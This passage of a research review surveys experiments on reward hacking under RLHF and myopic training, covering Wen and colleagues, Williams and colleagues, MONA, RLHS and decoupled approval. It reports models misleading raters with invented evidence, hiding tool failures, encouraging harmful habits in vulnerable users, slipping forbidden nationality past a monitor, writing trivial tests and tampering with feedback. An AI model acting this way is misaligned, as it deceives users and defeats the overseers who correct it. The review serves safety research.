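or 0 if that number is negative. In the worked case, m₁ / m₀ is exp(1) and β is 2, so λ is 0.5. The penalty cancels the advantage exactly, and the share of sycophantic answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the original model, the result is the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the ratings taught. It does nothing about the original 30%.

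Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. They tested neither version. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that a penalty on agreement can reduce sycophancy in best-of-N selection, but it is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a rougher one.

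Both versions also require knowing during training which claims are false and which answers endorse them. A user may only imply a belief, and an answer can support it by mentioning some facts and omitting others. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training against it may teach a model to exploit those mistakes.

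## Models that mislead raters and target vulnerable users, 2024

In 2024, two groups tested whether training would teach models to exploit a judge's mistakes when the reward covered only one or two responses. One group asked people to check a model's work before and after RLHF. The other trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom welcomed harmful advice.

### Three rewards for one answer

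*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward depends on whether an answer is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person, used because asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much.

Training raises only the score given by the stand-in for human raters, and a model can often raise that score without fooling anyone. For example, an earlier summarization model learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well on a formula. But if the stand-in shares people's weaknesses, such as a preference for confident arguments, a model that exploits them may convince people too.

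Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In question answering, the model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Panels of three to five people, working without time limits, had decided which answer was right. In programming, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

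Wen and colleagues used two versions of the training reward for question answering. One came from a task-specific reward model trained to imitate people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. Student raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

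As in textbook RLHF, each episode consisted of one problem and one answer, so there was no longer horizon for anyone to shorten.

### What the raters accepted

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the arguments. They had three minutes for each argument and could read the passage while judging. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

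RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the ratings considerably:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

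The last column shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase isn't explained by a change in which problems it could solve.

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Their error rate had risen by 15.6 percentage points, but their approval of the model's answers had risen by only 6.0. If the model was right about as often as before, raters must also have approved fewer of its correct answers. In that case, RLHF had made it harder for people to tell the model's good arguments from its bad ones, rather than simply making every argument more appealing.

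### How wrong answers got past the raters

Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, some of it irrelevant or nonsensical. It sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for a single answer, quoted the passage selectively, and made subtler causal errors. In one case, it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

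Through RLHF, the programming model learned to write wrong programs that could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, although it had never seen these tests in training. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, the post-RLHF program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the pre-RLHF program passed 58.3%, yet the rater accepted only the post-RLHF program.

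Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The model also made fewer of the common errors that raters often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A model can do all this without planning to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model researchers had trained to write flawed code. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. This doesn't prove that the model had no plan, but it suggests that a detector built for deception planted by researchers may miss misleading behavior encouraged by ratings.

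### The same horizon with a different reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward. In question answering, the model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and in programming only for passing every test. Each answer was still rewarded separately, so this changed the reward without changing the horizon.

The models became more accurate. On 160 of the original 250 problems in each task, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the training rewards. In programming, the raters' confidence also better predicted whether they were right.

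In the question-answering experiment, the oracle reward ignored the model's argument. The resulting arguments were generally unconvincing, so raters often said they were unsure, which didn't count as approval. The model therefore misled people less partly because it had no reason to persuade them, and it didn't necessarily learn to explain itself honestly. The comparison is still close to a direct test of the claim that short horizons remove the incentive to manipulate, because the misleading behavior varied with what the reward measured while the horizon stayed at one answer.

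### Whether the raters were simply rushed

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The raters had three minutes, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length.

Raters had the same time limit before and after RLHF, so time pressure alone can't explain why they did worse afterward. They also tried at least as hard. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming, they spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the later model and 540 on those from the earlier one, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later model's programs, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of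 0.049 from only ten raters.

But time pressure may well have been necessary for the effect. A rater with an hour could have found the passage that contradicted an invented quotation. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, and they list the role of ability as an open question. They also point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each answer, which is less than the three minutes raters had in the study.

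### A reward model that had not read the passage

In programming, the two-test training reward predicted a rater's judgments almost as well as a second rater would have, which weakens another objection, that the reward was too crude to represent people. The reward's correlation with raters' judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between real correctness and raters' judgments.

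The problem was more serious in question answering. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that both reward models had scored the arguments without being given the passage. The reward models could therefore score an argument on how plausible it sounded, but not on whether it was true.

The model that wrote the arguments also received little of the passage, because the code kept only the first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. Even before RLHF, the model had chosen answer B in 88.5% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the RLHF, the new models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. If a model usually can't find the right answer and its judge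 can't recognize it, the model can increase its reward mainly by sounding right.

They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the general reward model and gave both models the whole passage. They also rewrote the prompts and had Llama reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72% in their main comparison and from 36% to 70% in their training curves. In the original setup, reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

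A check by Chandna and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result in this setting. When they removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but rising reward no longer came with falling accuracy. Either the newer model or the new prompts must also have contributed, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

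The retest also used no human raters and covered only the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, to have the same fault, since it never saw a passage either. For programming, they ran only small checks. The code cut off the ends of about 30% of the problem descriptions because they were too long, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability even if confusing raters brought no advantage. The programming result is less damaged than the other two, but nobody in this exchange reran the training with the faults corrected.

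Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information by design, because real overseers often can't check a long source either. That is true of much oversight, but their paper had described the training as standard and hadn't mentioned that the reward model couldn't see the passage. Also, a developer who noticed that a model was guessing the answers to most of its training questions would normally fix the problem.

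The two results together suggest that training with a reward for a single answer may simply make the model more accurate when the reward can distinguish correct answers and the model can find them. When neither is possible, the model can still learn to be persuasive. The horizon was the same in both cases. Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they reasonably illustrate training under a judge who can't check the facts.

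### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accepted that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they thought this incentive had already affected deployed systems that optimized users' ratings. Micah Carroll, one of the three, had co-led an experiment on such ratings.

A model usually has no personal information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common. Users, however, describe their own situations, and a chatbot may keep notes on them from earlier conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would use such information to get better ratings.

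They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps until ratings stopped rising:

1. The current chatbot talks with a large number of simulated users. A second language model plays the users and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
2. The top sixteenth of conversations, ranked by average rating, become good examples, and the bottom sixteenth become bad ones. This stands in for users who press thumbs up or thumbs down.
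3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely, which produces the next version of the chatbot.

The ranking applies to whole conversations, and every reply in a selected conversation becomes an example. This amounts to per-response reward in conversations with one reply and per-episode reward in those with two. Williams and colleagues used both lengths:

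| Setting | Replies | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants to continue a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
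| Action advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To make trying it more likely |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the model had almost always behaved well before training, except when giving action advice, and the method could find new behavior only by sampling it at random. A simpler method that learned only from the good examples gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

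### What one rated reply was enough to teach

In the therapy-talk setting, simulated users wanted approval for habits such as gambling, theft and heavy drinking, and they rated the chatbot highly when it approved. One user was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking about selling medicine from work to pay for them. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to hide it. The chatbot was rated on a single reply, so it could not gain anything from later conversation.

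It isn't plausible that all users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to advise the others properly. The effect showed little sign of fading as the vulnerable group shrank.

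Some invented ratings show how targeting vulnerable users can raise a chatbot's average rating. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 5, while other users give encouragement a 3 and sound advice an 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 7.94, and one that always encourages averages 3.12. A chatbot that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 8.02. That is only 0.08 more than always giving sound advice, so a company that looked only at average ratings would probably not notice anything wrong.

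On these numbers, encouragement has the higher expected rating only when the chatbot is more than 56% sure that the user is vulnerable. If it starts from a 2% base rate, it needs a sign that is about 61 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. In a simulation, notes that call a user gullible easily meet that standard. Real clues are usually weaker, but a chatbot with a long memory has more of them to combine.

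The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits only in users who liked red, not in those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had learned to distinguish users by gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

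Ordinary tests mostly failed to detect this behavior. On two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a toxic-language test, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before training. For the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, the scores showed no difference. The test questions didn't contain the details that triggered the behavior.

Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable to write out its reasoning before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, but in one case it wrote that it needed to validate a user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy." Training had never rewarded it for a returning user, since each conversation ended after one reply. This is weak evidence of a long-term aim, because it is a single example, the prompt pressed the model hard for its motives, and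 written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. It does show that a model can give a long-term reason for behavior that only a short-term reward encouraged.

### What a second reply added

Lying about a booking worked in a single reply. The user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false confirmation pleased them immediately. An honest report of the error tended to get a low rating.

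Action advice differed in that, after the first reply, the simulation decided whether the user tried the harmful activity, and the chatbot's advice affected the odds. A user who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Part of the reward for its first reply therefore came from changing what the user did before the next rating.

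That is long-term influence on a very small scale, and strict per-response reward should remove the credit for it. Williams and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the behavior would disappear. Some might remain if users liked hearing that the activity was safe.

A second reply also helped the chatbot tell vulnerable users from others. In a version of therapy talk without notes, Williams and colleagues made the two groups' opening messages hard to distinguish. The chatbot struggled to identify vulnerable users when it had one reply, but did so easily when it had two. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so only the user's response to the first reply could reveal who was vulnerable. With equal numbers of each group, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of its conversations with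 other users.

These experiments lengthened the conversation and the reward horizon together, although the two can have separate effects. A longer conversation gives the chatbot more information about the user, and with a longer horizon, its first reply also gets credit for drawing that information out. If each response were rewarded separately, the chatbot would have no reason to ask a probing question that earned a low rating, but it could still use anything the user happened to reveal. A company that shortened the horizon while giving its chatbot a longer memory might reduce the probing but make the chatbot better at targeting vulnerable users.

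Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. They didn't see significantly more harmful behavior than with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method was too weak at that length. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of longer horizons under better methods.

### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviors by mixing examples of safe conversations into the training data. This had little effect in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the chatbot look safer although it was not much safer for the users it harmed. The added examples came from other kinds of conversation, which is likely why the chatbot's responses to vulnerable users changed so little.

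They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the flagged conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered a false confirmation, but they might never find out that the chatbot had questioned their plans because its tool was broken. The filter missed much of this even though Williams and colleagues had told it that users couldn't see the tool and that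 hiding an error was deception.

The filter missed much less in therapy talk and political questions. The conversations it left in were mostly borderline, but the chatbot trained on them still learned to behave harmfully. It apparently generalized from mild encouragement to the stronger kind that the filter would have removed. Deleting the worst examples doesn't stop the remaining ratings from rewarding milder forms of the same behavior.

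A filter is a second overseer, and its mistakes matter in the same way as the user's. Training favors replies that both please the user and pass the filter. If the filter detects lies better than it detects subtle discouragement, training favors subtle discouragement, and a shorter horizon would not change that.

### Whether simulated users prove anything

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, rather than real people, to rate the chatbots in their experiments. In most settings, the same language model simulated the users and was trained as the chatbot, which may have made those users unusually easy for it to predict. They acknowledge that parts of the simulation were plainly artificial. The booking tool always failed, and harmful activities led to good experiences.

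Williams and colleagues replied that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would. If the chatbot can find and exploit 2% of users, most people's good judgment doesn't protect that 2%. A few real users do reward a chatbot for validating something harmful, and many others can't see what the software is doing. Williams and colleagues also noted that repeatedly deploying manipulative chatbots to collect people's ratings would have been expensive and might have been unethical.

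The reply addresses the objection that most people aren't like these users, but it leaves open whether real vulnerable users leave clues as clear as those in the notes, and whether their ratings are consistent enough to learn from. Thumbs-up data is also sparse, and some vulnerable people would presumably rate a chatbot badly if the company waited to ask until they had seen the results of its advice.

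Williams and colleagues cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as support from real people, but that support is weaker now than in 2024. Chandna and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply directly to the user-feedback experiment, because it concerned a reward model that lacked the facts. In therapy talk, some users wanted bad advice and rewarded it. Giving the chatbot more information wouldn't help with that, and it might make the targeting more precise.

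### Whether the findings hold for other models

Williams and colleagues repeated their training on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior increased substantially in these too, so the effect is not limited to one model or to the smallest sizes. They had tuned the training settings less carefully for Gemma, so they regarded those results as a lower bound.

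Wen and colleagues' result has replicated less well in other models. They used Llama 2 7B to answer questions and a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write programs, and the question-answering effect disappeared in the retest with Llama 3.1, with or without the full passages. All these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

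Greater ability could make a model either less or more likely to mislead people. A model that finds the right answer more often has less to gain from defending a wrong one, as the corrected retest suggests. But it may also be better at persuading people and at working out what a particular user wants to hear. Finding the right answer more often would not help in therapy conversations, because the chatbot could already give good advice before training on vulnerable users' ratings taught it to give something else.

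## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval, 2025

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues gave two groups of AI agents the same rewards and varied only whether training credited an action with later rewards. Wen and colleagues had instead changed the reward and kept the horizon at one answer. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of which incentives a short horizon removes. They call their short-horizon method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

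### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that bring high reward now or later. MONA drops the later rewards from the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in their place. In situation s, the best action a is the one that maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward. The approval, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task.

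Suppose an agent has to book a trip, and its first step is to check the visa rules. The immediate reward is 0 because it hasn't booked anything, but an overseer who understands why visas matter can give the step an approval of 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this judgment, because over many attempts it reinforces checking visas if that tends to lead to successful trips. It could also reinforce a step nobody understands if that step tends to lead to generous ratings. MONA reinforces a preparatory step only as far as the overseer expects it to help.

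Christiano's imagined overseer, Hugh, was supposed to look ahead in much the same way. MONA adds the condition that approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. Within that limit, overseers can use almost any method, including a prediction market or a long research project. They can also let the agent explain its action first, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may help a bad action win approval.

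### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state their main claim in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could increase its score by controlling it. They use the same test that Carroll and colleagues use for manipulation, which checks whether a diagram of causes and effects has a path from the agent's action to a reward that counts toward its score.

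Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, every later one in the episode. Each situation produces a reward that counts toward the agent's objective, so the agent has a control incentive over every later situation and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. According to the theorem, the agent then has a control incentive over those two and the situation its action directly produces, but over nothing later.

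The proof takes only a few lines once the diagram is drawn, so the theorem is only as reliable as the diagram. The theorem fails if later events can affect the approval by a route the diagram leaves out.

The theorem does not rule out an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well, and that MONA cannot solve sycophancy.

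The theorem also concerns only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a multi-step plan because of a "character" it acquired in some other way.

### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple programming problems. In step one, the agent wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. In step two, the agent wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed.

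An agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but too easy. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, gave an example in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. If the task is to count something in a list, the agent can test only the empty list, for which the answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0.

The horizon changes which tests the model has an incentive to write. In the experiment, the score for the tests counted one tenth as much as the score for the program. As an invented example, suppose varied tests score 1 and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both scores, so the total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for varied tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones. MONA credits that step with only the test score, which is 0.1 for varied tests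 and 0.09 for trivial ones, so it favors varied tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning came to write trivial tests and earned more measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training but did not settle on them.

Filan asked why MONA's tests hadn't become trivial, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. If trivial tests scored exactly 1, MONA would have no reason to prefer varied ones. Lindner replied that it would have no reason to prefer trivial ones either, and that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The researchers had not tried a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore have depended on an overseer who couldn't identify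 the trick but still rated its first step slightly below honest work.

The agent could also cheat within step two alone, by writing a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this kind of single-step cheating, so the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs. The model would otherwise have been too good at these problems to improve much, so they also told it in its instructions that it was a bad programmer. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

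### Loan decisions and forbidden information

In the second experiment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the rewriting. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the decision they rewarded, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent could therefore get more reward by passing on the nationality without the monitor noticing.

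Under ordinary reinforcement learning, agents learned to do this while almost never triggering the monitor, and they scored higher than the applications' other details could explain. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents triggered the monitor just as rarely. They scored about as high as an agent could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

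In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still passed on nationality without mentioning it openly. The monitor therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to competing, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up, but the result still shows that a longer horizon doesn't always produce multi-step reward hacking.

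### A camera, a hole and two boxes

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, the episode continues and the agent can push in a second box for more reward.

Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. The total rewards are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, respectively, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera. An agent with a horizon of one move relies on the overseer's approval, which favors moving a box toward the hole.

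Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon between these extremes. A multi-step version of MONA sums the immediate rewards over a fixed number of moves, then adds the overseer's approval for what comes next. With perfect approval, agents with a horizon of one move behaved as intended, but those with a long enough horizon blocked the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one move ahead tended to fail at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. They could still find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera, because they already knew that was the behavior to prevent. A designer who doesn't know how an agent might manipulate its overseer wouldn't know which horizon is too long.

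*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent preprint (Heath, March 2026), gives results for a neural-network version of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and performed the intended behavior 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they don't independently replicate the neural-network result. Heath did rerun a simpler version that doesn't use a neural network.

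### Why hacking returned when approval used outcomes

An overseer may prefer to simulate the result of a step rather than predict how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They had a separate, fixed model decide on the loan using each rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting.

The agent again learned to pass on nationality, in a form that influenced the fixed model's decisions. Training still credited the rewriting only with its own score, so the horizon was one step throughout. But simulating the decision allowed the rewriting to affect the approval through the fixed model's decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still learn to influence the fixed model. Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2020 to letting overseers wait for results before rating actions.

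Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help if she completed the task herself. Next, she can predict the step's value assuming the agent will continue. The least safe is to observe the real outcome and use it as the score, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Traders might notice that a rewritten application reveals nationality and bid up the expected reward, and the overseer would then approve a trick she doesn't know about.

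Filan pointed out that an overseer could make the same mistake in her own reasoning. She won't approve an odd step if she doesn't realize it will lead to high reward, or if she sees that the reward would come from a trick. The danger arises when she correctly expects a good result but doesn't see how the agent would get it. In Filan's example, an agent sets up another system to pursue a goal, and the overseer can predict that this system will succeed but not what it will do.

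Lindner agreed that MONA can fail in such cases. He thought they would be uncommon, because someone who can predict a plan's result well will usually notice if the steps leading to it are bad. He gave no evidence for this, and companies often approve plans for their expected profits without examining every step.

### Ratings given in hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite, that raters see outcomes before they rate. They are concerned about advice whose value depends on what happens after the conversation. A person who rates such advice immediately has to predict the result, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic.

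Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a second language model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice. The rater sees the simulated outcome before giving a score. The simulation may be inaccurate, but they argue that the chatbot can't exploit the inaccuracies if the second model is never shown what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a chatbot acting as a shopping assistant. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the full product details. They scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid.

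With simulated users and immediate ratings, one model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. When a smaller, less accurate model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop using answers from one of two trained models. Each participant rated the service before and after learning whether the product they bought met the requirement.

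| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both models, so their immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one was misleading its customers. This is good evidence that a chatbot can gain by deceiving people within a single interaction. The evidence that hindsight reduces sycophancy is weaker. It comes from a test of how much a model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences. Liang and colleagues trained these models only on shopping conversations, so the test measured whether the benefit carried over to other subjects. Lower scores are better, and the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on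 immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

### Whether raters should see outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues argue against using this method for highly capable future systems. Seeing the outcome lets the overseer detect a false claim, but the overseer may also reward the agent for preparing a trick that makes the outcome look good.

| | Overseer predicts the outcome | Overseer sees a simulated outcome |
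|---|---|---|
| Chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution | High rating if the overseer believes it | Low rating once the simulation shows that it doesn't |
| Agent passes on nationality in a loan application | No extra approval if the overseer doesn't notice | Extra approval because the loan decision scores better |

The two results are compatible, because hindsight helps when the overseer can recognize a bad outcome once she sees it. The simulation in the shop showed a customer who needed 8K learning that the television didn't have it, so the harm was visible. In the loan task, the decision scored well precisely when it used nationality, so its reward hid the harm.

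The theory in *RLHS* depends on this condition too. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of consequences can compare two courses of events almost as well as one who sees everything that follows. The error in the comparison is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, seeing 50 steps leaves an error below 0.05. However, the proof assumes that the rater's preferences reflect the true value of what she sees, and more hindsight wouldn't correct the judgment of a user who already depends on the chatbot.

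Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping approval based on predictions and using other methods, such as AI assistance for the overseer, to catch deception within a step. This doesn't yet solve the shopping problem, where the deception happened within a single conversation and an overseer without the product details couldn't have detected it. Neither group tested both kinds of deception in the same task, so it is unclear whether some combination of prediction and hindsight would protect against both.

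### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that tries to keep the action an agent carries out from influencing the rating it learns from. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently. It carries out one and learns only from the overseer's rating of the other. Ngo, a coauthor, argued against myopic training the same year.

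Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 0.8 and tampering deserves 0.2, but tampering adds 5 to any rating given at that step. If the overseer rates the action the agent carries out, tampering scores 5.2, well above the 0.8 for honest work. Suppose instead that the agent tampers 10% of the time and submits a separately chosen action for rating. Any submitted action then has a 10% chance of receiving the extra 5, which adds 0.5 to its average rating. Honest work averages 1.3 and tampering 0.7, so training favors honest work even though the agent sometimes corrupts the ratings.

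Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients. The expected update is the average of the product of the rating and a term that describes how to make the rated action more likely. Tampering corrupts the rating by an amount that depends on the action carried out, which the agent chose independently of the rated one. The corruption's contribution to the update is therefore the average corruption multiplied by the average of that term. The term averages to zero because an agent can't make all its actions more likely at once, so the corruption doesn't change the expected update.

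Tests of the method used a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with that feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The simulated overseer did not try to penalize tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
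| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often tampering happened by accident. The agents with one-step approval tampered much less than the ordinary one, though they also received a different kind of feedback, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference. They tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they didn't try to create opportunities to do so. This closely matches the control-incentive theorem, since a short horizon discourages preparing to tamper but still leaves an incentive to tamper when the benefit is immediate.

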